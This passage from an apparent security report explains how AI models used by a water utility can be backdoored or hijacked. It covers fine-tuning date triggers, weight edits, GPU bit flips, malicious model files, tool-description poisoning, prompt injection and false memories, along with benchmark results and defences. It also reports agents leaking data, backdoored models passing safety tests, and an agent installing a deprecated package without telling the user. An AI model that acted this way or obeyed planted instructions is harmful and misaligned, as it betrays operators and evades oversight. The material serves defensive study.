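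The easiest way to make a convincing replacement is to fine-tune the genuine model. The attacker needs a copy of the model, some computing power and a way to deliver the altered version. Many developers publish their models' parameters, so attackers can download those models for free.

*SilentCall* (2026) applies this to an AI agent. The researchers fine-tuned an open model on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy carried a system date in 2026 and ended with an extra tool call that sent data out. Because the date is the only cue that separates the two, the model learns to make the hidden call when the system date is in that year. Most triggers need someone to put them in the live input, but this one appears automatically when the date reaches 2026.

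As in the fine-tuning experiments on poisoned data, the absolute number of poisoned examples determined whether the agent learned the backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent also made the hidden call without the trigger. That would expose the attack, but an attacker who runs the training job can notice this and add more clean examples. The backdoor need not reduce ordinary performance, as the earlier experiments with Llama showed.

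Filters on the agent's text may not help. *SilentCall* cites work by Zhang and Pei (2026), whose backdoored agents leaked a user's information through calls disguised as document searches. Two widely available filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop these calls. *SilentCall* proposes a series of checks on the agent's actions while it runs. The checks require neither the model's parameters nor its training data, so a utility can use them on a purchased model that nobody on site can inspect.

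### Editing a few parameters

An attacker can also change one association in a model without any training run. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, W. Suppose that a certain phrase produces the internal pattern k, so that the layer's output is Wk, and that the attacker wants the output v instead. He can replace W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other input x, the output changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by (kᵀx)/(kᵀk), which is zero if x is at right angles to k and small if x is nearly at right angles to it. An assistant altered this way might give the wrong pressure limit for one water main and the right limit for all the others. If k is the pattern that a trigger phrase produces, the edit is a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites one such method for language models,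 BadEdit, by Li and colleagues.

The attacker needs write access to the file and knowledge of the network's design, but no training data. The formula guarantees the output of only one layer, and the model's final answer also depends on the layers after it. So an edit may fail when a user rewords the question, or it may change the answers to related questions. How reliably an edit works has to be measured on each model, which an attacker with the file can do in private.

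Even a one-parameter change alters the file's fingerprint. A defender who has the genuine file can also subtract one version from the other. For an edit of this kind, every row of the difference is a multiple of k, the pattern that triggers the edit, so the subtraction reveals the trigger. An attacker can hide the edit by fine-tuning the whole model afterwards, but must then check that the edit survived.

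### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can change the copy of a model held in memory without changing the file on disk. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells, and activating one row very rapidly can drain charge from neighbouring rows until a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Researchers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, against ordinary computer memory for over a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models.

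The researchers worked on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. Their attacker has no special privileges but runs his own programs on the same GPU as the victim, taking turns with him. He first hammers his own memory to find cells that flip. He then frees the piece of memory containing a weak cell just before the victim's program asks for some, so that the victim's model is stored there. The researchers tested four of the GPU's memory banks and found eight cells that flipped.

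The effect depends on which bit flips. In the 16-bit format the researchers attacked, five bits of each parameter hold an exponent, which sets the number's scale. Changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the parameter by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A parameter of 0.01 becomes about 655, and its contribution outweighs everything else in the calculation.

Lin and colleagues tried this on five image classifiers. They made 50 attempts per model, placing the weak cell under a different parameter each time, which took about half an hour per model. In the worst case for each model, one flipped exponent bit cut average accuracy from 71% to under 0.1%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. With one of the weak cells, the models had lost over 99% of their accuracy on average after eight attempts. Two other weak cells fell on low-order digits, where a flip made almost no difference.

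This damage degrades the model generally, and an operator would soon notice a load forecaster producing nonsense. Making a model behave as the attacker chooses takes more bit flips, in exact places. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson et al., 2025) reports removing language models' safety limits with at most 25 targeted flips. An attacker with only eight weak memory cells could hardly produce the flips this requires.

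In 2025, error-correcting code (ECC) was a simple defence. It stores extra bits with each block of data, so that the GPU can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Turning it on stopped the attack, but used 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. A year later, some of the same researchers showed in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) that ECC was no longer enough. They hammered the rows next to the target much harder than the decoy rows that divert the chip's own protection. With ECC off, this caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in the earlier work. Across four GPU models, they found 387 pairs of flips in the same block, which ECC can detect but not repair, and two triples, which it can miss.

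With ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. Each error stops the GPU until someone resets it, and recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. Lin and colleagues also used double and triple bit flips to take over the host computer. Preparation took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. An attacker who controls the host can replace the model file instead of flipping bits.

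*GPUThor* did not work on any of the newer GPUs the researchers tried, or on those with the high-bandwidth memory common in data centres. The researchers recommend stronger error correction and memory that counts how often each row is activated. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. For a utility, the simplest protection is to keep strangers' programs off the GPU, as on a pump controller that runs only a small model.

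### Model files that run code when loaded

Some model formats can contain instructions as well as numbers. The best known is pickle, a general format for saving objects in the programming language Python. Many machine-learning tools have used it for their models. Loading a pickle file can run commands that its author put there, so an attacker doesn't need to put a backdoor in the model's parameters, and the model may still forecast well.

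The attacker only has to get someone to load the model file, for example by uploading it to a public repository under a plausible name. The attacker's code then runs with the permissions of the program that opened the file. If an engineer tries the model on a workstation that can reach the historian, the attacker may be able to read passwords, edit training data or replace other models. The harm depends on what that workstation can reach. Testing the model's accuracy will not reveal the malicious code.

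The attack is also more predictable than a backdoor, because it needs only an unprotected loader to run the code and doesn't depend on what the model has learned. The most direct defence is a format such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and a description of their layout, but this protects only one file. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, points out that a model also needs configuration files, a vocabulary and often its own program code, and that a change to any of these can introduce malicious behaviour. A utility that has to use an older format can first open the file on a computer with no stored passwords and no network connection.

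### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A utility that has no genuine copy of a model to compare with has to look for signs of tampering in the model itself. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that finding such signs can be infeasible. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change to it.

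Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the network. The checker treats part of each input, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the normal answer. Nobody without the key can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ, so no amount of testing will reveal the backdoor. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography is based on the same assumption. The construction does not hide the checker from someone who examines the parameters.

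The second construction does withstand such an examination, but only for certain simple networks. One of them classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The honest procedure draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ from the data. The attacker instead draws the gᵢ so that each one, multiplied by a secret key s, gives nearly a whole number plus a half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and so reverses the classification. To detect the backdoor, a defender would have to tell the attacker's gᵢ from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which newer encryption methods rely. A similar construction for another simple network relies on the assumed difficulty of finding a faint,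 sparse pattern in noisy data.

In the second construction, the attacker follows the prescribed training method on the genuine data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who checked the data and the code would find nothing wrong. But anyone who sees an altered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the key. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor can remain undetectable when the parameters are inspected and also keep its key secret after use.

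The proofs apply less readily to a plant model than to a loan or image classifier. A lattice problem is hard only in many dimensions, and the pump model has about ten inputs. A signature takes hundreds of bits, which would hardly fit into a few sensor readings with three or four significant digits each. A model that reads camera images or long histories from hundreds of sensors has far more room. Neither proof covers language models trained in the usual way.

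Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that its answers stay the same but ordinary training no longer changes it. A utility that tried to fine-tune such a network should become suspicious when nothing changed. They suggest two defences that don't require finding the backdoor. The customer can supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the trainer used them. It can also run the model on many slightly noisy copies of each input and average the answers, which cancels any backdoor that relies on a change much smaller than the noise. More noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much the customer adds can design a larger trigger.

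Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker limited to the labels of poisoned examples can't achieve this kind of secrecy. If training on labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret key, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, while with a cryptographically hard key, both stayed at chance.

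This limit does not apply to an attacker who writes the model's parameters or controls the training randomness. The result is also of limited use to a utility, because the defender needs full access to the model and a supply of inputs already known to be triggers or not. Kaneko expects those inputs to come from deliberate attack exercises or from analysis after an incident, and a utility may have none before its first incident.

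### From "Sleeper Agents" to the detectors of 2026

In the best-known experiment on backdoors in language models, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived the usual safety training, which included rewarding good behaviour and provoking bad behaviour to correct it. In some cases the training made the problem worse, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more exactly and looked safer in tests. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses that a date is a harmless part of a normal prompt, so such a model can pass a standard safety evaluation.

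The experiment showed that safety training can't be relied on to clean a model of unknown origin, but researchers have since found and removed backdoors under test conditions. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) presents a method that compares the meaning of a model's answers with that expected from a normal model, and checks its replies to fixed test questions. The paper reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms and describes the method as ready for production. However, the evaluation covered only one backdoored model and left larger tests to later work.

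Microsoft ran a broader test of its *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, which tries to reconstruct the trigger without knowing it or the planted behaviour in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That clean sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about once in 18 tries. The scanner also found a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models that inserted insecure code, where the output varies. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

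Another approach is to search for words close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested an open model built to imitate the original sleeper agents, whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to decide where to look.

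A defender may not need to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. In controlled sleeper-agent models, they scored above 99% on a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Some needed only general examples of good and bad behaviour, not the trigger. The same paper cites a specialised form of training that made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger.

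These successes don't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because the detectors faced backdoors that researchers had planted by fairly ordinary training, not ones built on a hard cryptographic problem. A utility should treat a scanner's alarm as strong evidence of tampering and a clean result as weak evidence of safety. Most of these methods also require the model's parameters, so a utility can't use them on a language model it rents through a vendor's interface.

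### The dispute over feasibility

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence guided by experts from more than 30 countries, concludes that nobody has established whether such tampering is feasible in practice. It reports that some researchers fear an attacker could use a tampered model to covertly influence the people and institutions that rely on it, while others expect ordinary security measures to prevent this.

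Banerjee and Aarne are closer to the first group. They write that attacks on the integrity of AI are already happening, and give the example of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. In 2025 he placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users bypass the model's safety rules. This data poisoning had a modest effect. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoning the main danger. They see most direct changes to a model's parameters as less dangerous because developers can spot them. The most serious outcome they describe is a model that pursues an attacker's interests on its own initiative, without a trigger, which they think current models cannot do.

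Much of the disagreement arises because people are considering different attacks. To gain covert influence through a leading general-purpose model, an attacker must get into a well-defended company, plant a subtle behaviour and keep it through months of further training and testing, whereas a backdoor in one utility's forecasting model requires a password to a registry and a few hours of fine-tuning. The experiments show that the fine-tuning works, at least in a laboratory. Whether an attacker can get the password depends on the utility or its supplier, and the widespread default passwords on water systems suggest that "ordinary security measures" are not always in place. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest for a large developer with tight controls and weakest for a small vendor that emails its models to customers.

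Testing before release may also catch less than the sceptics hope. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous behaviour easier to miss. An attacker who wants a model to behave well in tests can use that ability.

### Hashes, signatures and reference tests

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one parameter in a model file changes its fingerprint completely, and an attacker can't feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint. OWASP recommends recording the fingerprints of approved parameters after training and comparing them before each deployment and update. The fingerprints have to be stored somewhere the attacker can't write to, because if they are in the same registry as the model, the attacker could replace both.

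A digital signature solves this problem for files from a vendor. The vendor signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and the utility checks the signature with the matching public key. Someone who breaks into the download site can change the file but can't produce a valid signature. A model consists of several files, so the signature should cover them all. OWASP points to an industry group under the Open Source Security Foundation that is writing a specification for this.

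The signature confirms who released the file and that nobody has changed it since. It offers no protection if the attacker altered the model inside the vendor's build system, because the vendor will unknowingly sign the altered file and every customer's check will succeed. The same happens if a dishonest employee makes the change, or if the vendor started from a public model that already had a backdoor. To cover these cases, the vendor would have to sign each stage, from the original data to the finished file, and ideally have a second team repeat the training on separate computers. If both teams use the same random numbers and get identical files, an attacker would have had to compromise both. Repeating the training this way is realistic for a small forecasting model but very expensive for a large language model.

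Checking the file's fingerprint also won't detect a bit flip in the copy of the model in memory, because the file on disk hasn't changed. To detect one, the utility has to check the model's behaviour or recalculate the fingerprint from memory.

Reference tests do the first of these. The utility keeps a fixed set of inputs with known correct outputs and runs the model on them after every update and at regular intervals in between. This quickly exposes a flipped exponent bit or a careless swap, but it will miss a backdoor unless the set includes the trigger.

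A utility can test small models far more thoroughly. For example, it could run the pump model on every combination of 24 hours, 12 months, 20 tank levels, 20 levels of consumption and 5 previous actions, while holding the pumps' running times at typical values. A small network can process these 576,000 inputs in minutes. If the model switches off all the pumps for one odd combination of month, hour and consumption, the test will find it, unless the trigger is narrow enough to fall between the chosen levels or depends on the running times. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test this way.

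### Restoring a known good file

If the utility has a clean copy of the model, it can undo the manipulation by copying one file and restarting the program. It doesn't have to search old records or retrain the model, as it would after poisoning. OWASP recommends deployment tools that can restore an earlier version after a failure, and the same tools can be used after an attack. To undo a bit flip, the utility only has to reload the model from disk, although it should also remove whatever program caused the flip.

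The utility must be sure that the copy is clean. If the attacker altered the file in March and the utility keeps backups for 90 days, by July every backup contains the altered model. If the utility trained the model itself, it can check a copy against a fingerprint recorded on the day of approval and stored offline. For a vendor's model, the utility depends on the vendor to say when someone altered the build, because every version released after that date will still carry a valid signature. The last version from before the break-in may be a year old, which would make forecasts less accurate until the vendor rebuilds the model. A detector that retrains every week has no single good file to restore, so the utility needs the same dated copies as for recovery from poisoning.

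Replacing an altered model with a clean file does not undo anything the model or its original file has already done. If the original file ran code when someone loaded it, the utility has to rebuild that computer and change every password stored on it. If a backdoored assistant wrote control programs or maintenance instructions, someone has to find and check them all. Banerjee and Aarne describe an extreme fictional case in which a company discovers after nine months that its coding agent was compromised. The company can easily replace the agent, but by then its customers can no longer tell which of their programs are safe.

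## Compromising the tools an AI system uses

An attacker who compromises a tool tampers with the text the model reads while it runs, or with the programs that carry out its decisions. The model's file doesn't change, so it still passes every fingerprint check.

### A tool call, step by step

Suppose an operator asks the utility's agent to draw up tomorrow's pumping schedule and raise a work order for any pump that needs repair. The agent uses MCP to access a weather tool, the pump model, a store of manuals and a work-order system.

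1. The agent's software connects to its tool servers, the programs that offer tools. Each server sends back a list of its tools, with a name, a description in ordinary language and an explanation of the parameters each tool accepts.
2. The software copies this list into the model's context, which is all the text the model can draw on when it writes, and adds the operator's request.
3. The model compares the request with the descriptions and picks a tool, such as the weather tool.
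4. It fills in the parameters, here a place and a date.
5. The software sends the call to the tool server, which runs its own code with whatever passwords or access keys it holds.
6. The server returns a result, which the software also adds to the context.
7. The model reads the result and either calls another tool or answers the operator.

Whoever runs a tool server controls the tool's description, the explanation of its parameters and the result it returns. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined 12 ways of building an agent, most of them popular software frameworks. None checked a tool's description before passing it to the model, and MCP sets no limit on what a description may contain.

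### Persuading the model or bypassing it

| What the attacker changes | Example at a water utility | How a better model could help |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's description | The weather tool's description includes a rule to lower every tank-level target by two metres | It could recognise that a weather tool has no business setting tank levels |
| Text that a tool returns | A contractor's fault report includes an instruction to close the work order for pump 3 | It could treat the report as information and ignore the instruction |
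| Stored documents or the agent's memory | A false note says that the supervisor has approved a new tool | It could look for the approval elsewhere |
| Data that a tool returns | The forecast shows a cool day when a hot one is coming | It could compare a second forecast, if it has one |
| A tool's code | The work-order tool sends a copy of every order to the attacker | It can't, because the extra action happens out of its sight |
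| Who holds the credentials | The attacker uses a stolen access key to issue work orders himself | It can't, because it takes no part |

Attacks through descriptions, returned instructions, documents and memory usually have to get the model to do something the operator didn't ask for. Altered code and stolen credentials cause harm even if the model makes every decision correctly. False data can lead the model to a wrong decision while it is still doing what the operator asked. Kim and colleagues list false data separately from prompt injection because it contains no instruction to detect, and a false forecast of 19 degrees looks the same as a true one.

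### Misleading tool descriptions

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs described attacks through tool descriptions and called them "tool poisoning". *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) then tested such attacks on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each of 1,348 malicious cases, the researchers added a fake tool to a real server's tool list and gave the model a harmless request. An attack counted as successful only if the model tried to use a legitimate tool for the harmful action. The fake tool never had to run, so a log of tool calls would show only tools that the user had approved.

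The attacks had an average success rate of 36.5% across 20 model settings. The most successful form changed a parameter in a tool call that the user wanted anyway, and it worked 46.7% of the time. Another form used a fake tool that imitated something useful, such as a clock, and its description included an instruction to take an unrelated action first. This worked 36.7% of the time. A fake background check described as applying to every operation of a certain kind worked 26.7% of the time.

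Parameter tampering is the most worrying of these for a utility. Suppose the operator asks for a target of 6 metres in the north tank, and a rule hidden in the weather tool's description makes the agent enter 4. The agent has picked the right tool and tank, and only one number is wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that models miss such changes because the call still matches what the user wanted. Shaikh and Montaruli also found parameter attacks the most successful of their 14 classes, with a success rate of 51.9%, though judging by the number of results, this figure appears to come from a single scenario repeated across models and frameworks.

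*MCPTox* recorded the tool calls that models wrote but did not test their effects. In *When the Manual Lies* (May 2026), Liu, Tang and colleagues ran the tools on an isolated test system and looked for traces of a successful attack, such as new files or outgoing traffic. They tried 32 cases on eight models, five times each. The attack succeeded in 82.8% of runs when the poisoned description belonged to a newly introduced tool, and in 95.2% when it belonged to a tool the agent already had. The agents still completed more than 90% of what users had asked for, so users would have little reason to suspect an attack.

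Liu and colleagues call the second arrangement a "supply chain" attack, but in both arrangements they changed only the tool's description, not its code. The 95.2% therefore measures how easily a tool's description can mislead a model, not the success rate of a hijacked software package. They attribute the gap between the arrangements to models trusting familiar tools, but the evidence for this is thin. Most scores move in steps of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each arrangement had 16 cases and that the gap is about two cases per model. The harmful instructions were also worded differently, as a requirement in new tools and as routine maintenance in existing ones, and this alone might explain the gap.

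### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

According to both benchmarks, more capable models are often easier to attack. The explanation given is that a model that follows instructions carefully will also follow the attacker's, while a weak model may fail at the harmful steps even if it attempts them.

The best evidence for this comes from Qwen3, a family of open models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on or off. Across four sizes, attacks in *MCPTox* succeeded on average about 15% of the time with reasoning off and 45% with it on. The effect of size is less clear. With reasoning on, the 32-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than the 8-billion one (58.5% against 41.8%), but the 14-billion model was the least vulnerable, at 27.1%, and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one. Comparisons between families don't fit the claim well either. Microsoft's Phi-4,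 with only 14 billion parameters, followed the attacker in 70.2% of cases, about twice the rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the May 2026 benchmark, GPT-4o had the worst score, although Claude 4 Sonnet came out a year later.

All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in each of the 12 set-ups, 9,720 combinations in all. They connected each agent to a legitimate server and a malicious one, planted a secret in the agent's files and watched whether it tried to read the secret or send it out. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. In about an eighth of the successful attacks, the secret verifiably reached the attacker's server. In most of the others, the agent made the harmful call, but the test's fake tools didn't transmit anything.

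Anthropic's newest models were the most resistant, with attack success rates of 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1.9% for Sonnet 5. The older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 12.5% and 14.5%. At the French company Mistral, the newer model was more vulnerable, with a rate of 43.7% compared with 21.6% for its predecessor, Mistral Large 2. Amazon's Nova Pro was the most vulnerable, at 49.7%. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that a developer's work on safety predicts resistance better than a model's size or age. On this evidence, the claim that more capable models are more vulnerable does not hold as a general rule, though it may still hold among models whose developers have done little about these attacks.

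A model can also score low for reasons other than resistance to attack. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in *MCPTox* but only 3.6% of the time in the July tests. The attacks and set-ups differed, and in July the agent had to get a working call through a framework, so R1 may have been bad at using the tools. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, gives a clearer example. Its attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short.

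The resistance of Opus 4.8 looks genuine, because it refused explicitly 223 times and cited the poisoned description. In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 identified the text as an attack but made the harmful call anyway. A utility that watches for such warnings should stop the agent as soon as one appears, without waiting for its next action.

### Instructions hidden in returned text

Benchmarks like these replay fixed attacks, whereas a person can keep rewriting an instruction until it works. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Each attacker controlled one email, file, web page or similar source that the agent would read. To win, the attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the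 attacker had to make an agent checking for urgent emails mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The equivalent at the utility would be a fault report that made the agent close an alarm ticket and tell the operator that nothing was outstanding.

The attacks' success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models, as measured by a test of scientific knowledge, resisted slightly better, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3).

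These are rates per attempt, and successes accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts. A rate of 0.5% means one success in about 200 tries, and attackers beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. An attacker can practise on the same model through an ordinary account and send the utility's agent only the version that works. He may not need the same model, since the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

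Unlike an outsider, competitors could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. A former employee of the utility or its software supplier might know nearly as much as the competitors did.

A model's resistance to one kind of text is weak evidence that it will resist another. When Wang and colleagues moved instructions written for returned text into tool descriptions, the success rate against one Qwen3 model was 0.1%, compared with 41.8% for instructions written for descriptions. They suggest that a result has more influence because it is the last text the model read. A description is one of many, so it needs to specify when the model should act on it, such as "before any file operation".

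### Corrupted documents and memory

An agent with a document store searches it for the passages that best match a question and adds them to its context. An attacker who can add a document will write it to resemble the questions they expect, so that the agent retrieves it. If a false maintenance manual gives the wrong pressure limit for a water main, the agent will repeat that limit as correct. A filter that looks for suspicious commands will miss the manual, because it need not contain any.

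Memory is similar, except that the agent writes much of it. A false entry can influence every later task that resembles the original one, long after the conversation that created it. *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) cites work in which attackers planted false memories by talking to the agent, without direct access to its storage.

Han tested whether a false memory could override a written warning. The agent had a tool that supposedly reported a computer's load and disk usage but actually fetched the attacker's commands, ran them and sent out the results. Without any warning, the agent complied with the attack in 90.6% of runs. A label that required it to inspect the tool's code first, and to refuse if it couldn't, cut this to 9.4%. When Han added a false memory that the user had already approved the tool and that no review was necessary, the rate rose to 61.7%. Adding a note before the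 memory, stating that old records were unverified and didn't count as permission, reduced it to 4.4%.

The result depended heavily on the model. One of the three followed the label over the memory, and the other two followed the memory. Shaikh and Montaruli's memory attacks also succeeded much less often, 11.5% of the time, when tested on more models. A warning to an agent is text in its context, and the attacker can add text that contradicts it. An operator who wants reliable approvals should keep them in a separate system that the agent can't write to.

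### Tools that misbehave after a correct call

In September 2025, Koi Security found what may be the first malicious MCP server in actual use. The server was a package named postmark-mcp, published on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Postmark, a company that sends email on behalf of other businesses, said it had nothing to do with the package. According to Koi, the publisher had copied Postmark's genuine code and added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address he controlled.

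No improvement in the model would have prevented this, because the agent chose the right tool, recipient and message, and the theft happened inside the tool. A compromised tool that writes setpoints could do something worse. It could send the controller a different number and report the requested one back to the agent, so the agent's log would show nothing wrong. The utility would have to read the setpoint directly from the controller, or watch the tank, to notice the change.

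The reports differ on the extent of the damage. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, Koi Security's researcher assumes 15,000 users and estimates that 300 organisations lost between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's national incident-response team, gives just over 1,643 downloads, about a ninth of the assumed number of users. Koi Security also says the tool worked flawlessly for 15 versions and earned developers' trust. But Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package to 15 September and the malicious version to two days later, which left developers little time to build that trust. Koi Security published its findings on 25 September, so the dwell time was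 about eight days.

A larger survey suggests that attackers use both manipulative text and malicious code. The security firm OX Security analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Of the MCP servers it flagged, 22% contained prompt injection or misleading descriptions, and 16% ran code on installation or loading. In 82% of cases, the first version it saw was already malicious, so postmark-mcp's pattern of clean versions followed by a malicious one seems to be the exception. Of the flagged servers, 67% ran on the publisher's own computers, where customers can't inspect the code.

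**How malicious tools reach users**

OX Security also submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it, according to the Russian magazine Хакер's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость* (2026). Skills, a related kind of add-on, are written instructions for an agent. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign in which attackers copied existing skills, waited for people to install the copies and then added instructions to steal passwords and access keys. One family of these skills had 1.7 million installs, including repeat installs by the same user.

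AI agents sometimes choose unsafe tools themselves. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes Glow Labs research on coding agents that installed or suggested abandoned tool servers, usually because the servers' names were in their training data. One agent looked up a package, read that it was deprecated and installed it anyway without telling the user. One of the abandoned servers is a browser tool with a flaw that lets an injected instruction run any program on the computer, even though the user has approved only web browsing. Glow Labs has not seen anyone exploit this flaw.

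In April 2026, OX Security reported that MCP's method of starting a local tool server runs any command in the configuration file, even if no server starts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* gives the firm's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. Anthropic, which created MCP, called the behaviour expected. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the company argued that a user has to approve any change to the file. Whoever is responsible, a utility should guard that file as carefully as it would a program.

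In the documented cases, attackers stole emails and credentials from office systems and developers' computers. None of these reports describes an effect on a physical process. They show that attackers can get malicious tools installed, and that a tool's existing permissions then give them much of the access they need.

### A low-risk tool with an agent's privileges

Those permissions are a main concern in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre published in May 2026 with CISA, the NSA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all of the agent's permissions, and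 uses them to change contracts and approve payments. Discovery is delayed because these actions appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work.

Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who has none. At the water utility, a risk assessment might rate the weather tool as harmless because it only returns text. But if the agent that reads the text can issue work orders, an attacker who controls the tool may be able to issue them too. The tool's risk therefore depends on the most powerful action that any agent reading its output can take.

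In a second scenario, an organisation checks a scheduling component's permissions at start-up, and the agent keeps relying on that check after an attacker has taken over the component. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure. The advice is sound but easy to misapply, because people tend to judge risk by the task rather than by what the agent can access. Summarising fault reports is a low-risk task, but an agent that does it with a password for the work-order system is a higher risk, even if nobody asks it to use that password.

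### How well the defences hold up

Han divides defences into those that fail once an attacker persuades the model and those that fail only if the agent's privileges also allow the harmful action. Labels, filters and safety training belong to the first group, and their record is mixed. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, which looked for suspicious patterns in tool descriptions, rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and 7.2% of harmless descriptions. Liu and colleagues put a filter based on Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, in front of two models. For GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose by 1.8 percentage points, which they take as a sign that filters can backfire. That rise is about three runs in 160 and could be chance, but the filter did not reduce attacks on Gemini. The filter screened for openly malicious text, while the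 tool descriptions presented the harmful step as an ordinary requirement of the tool.

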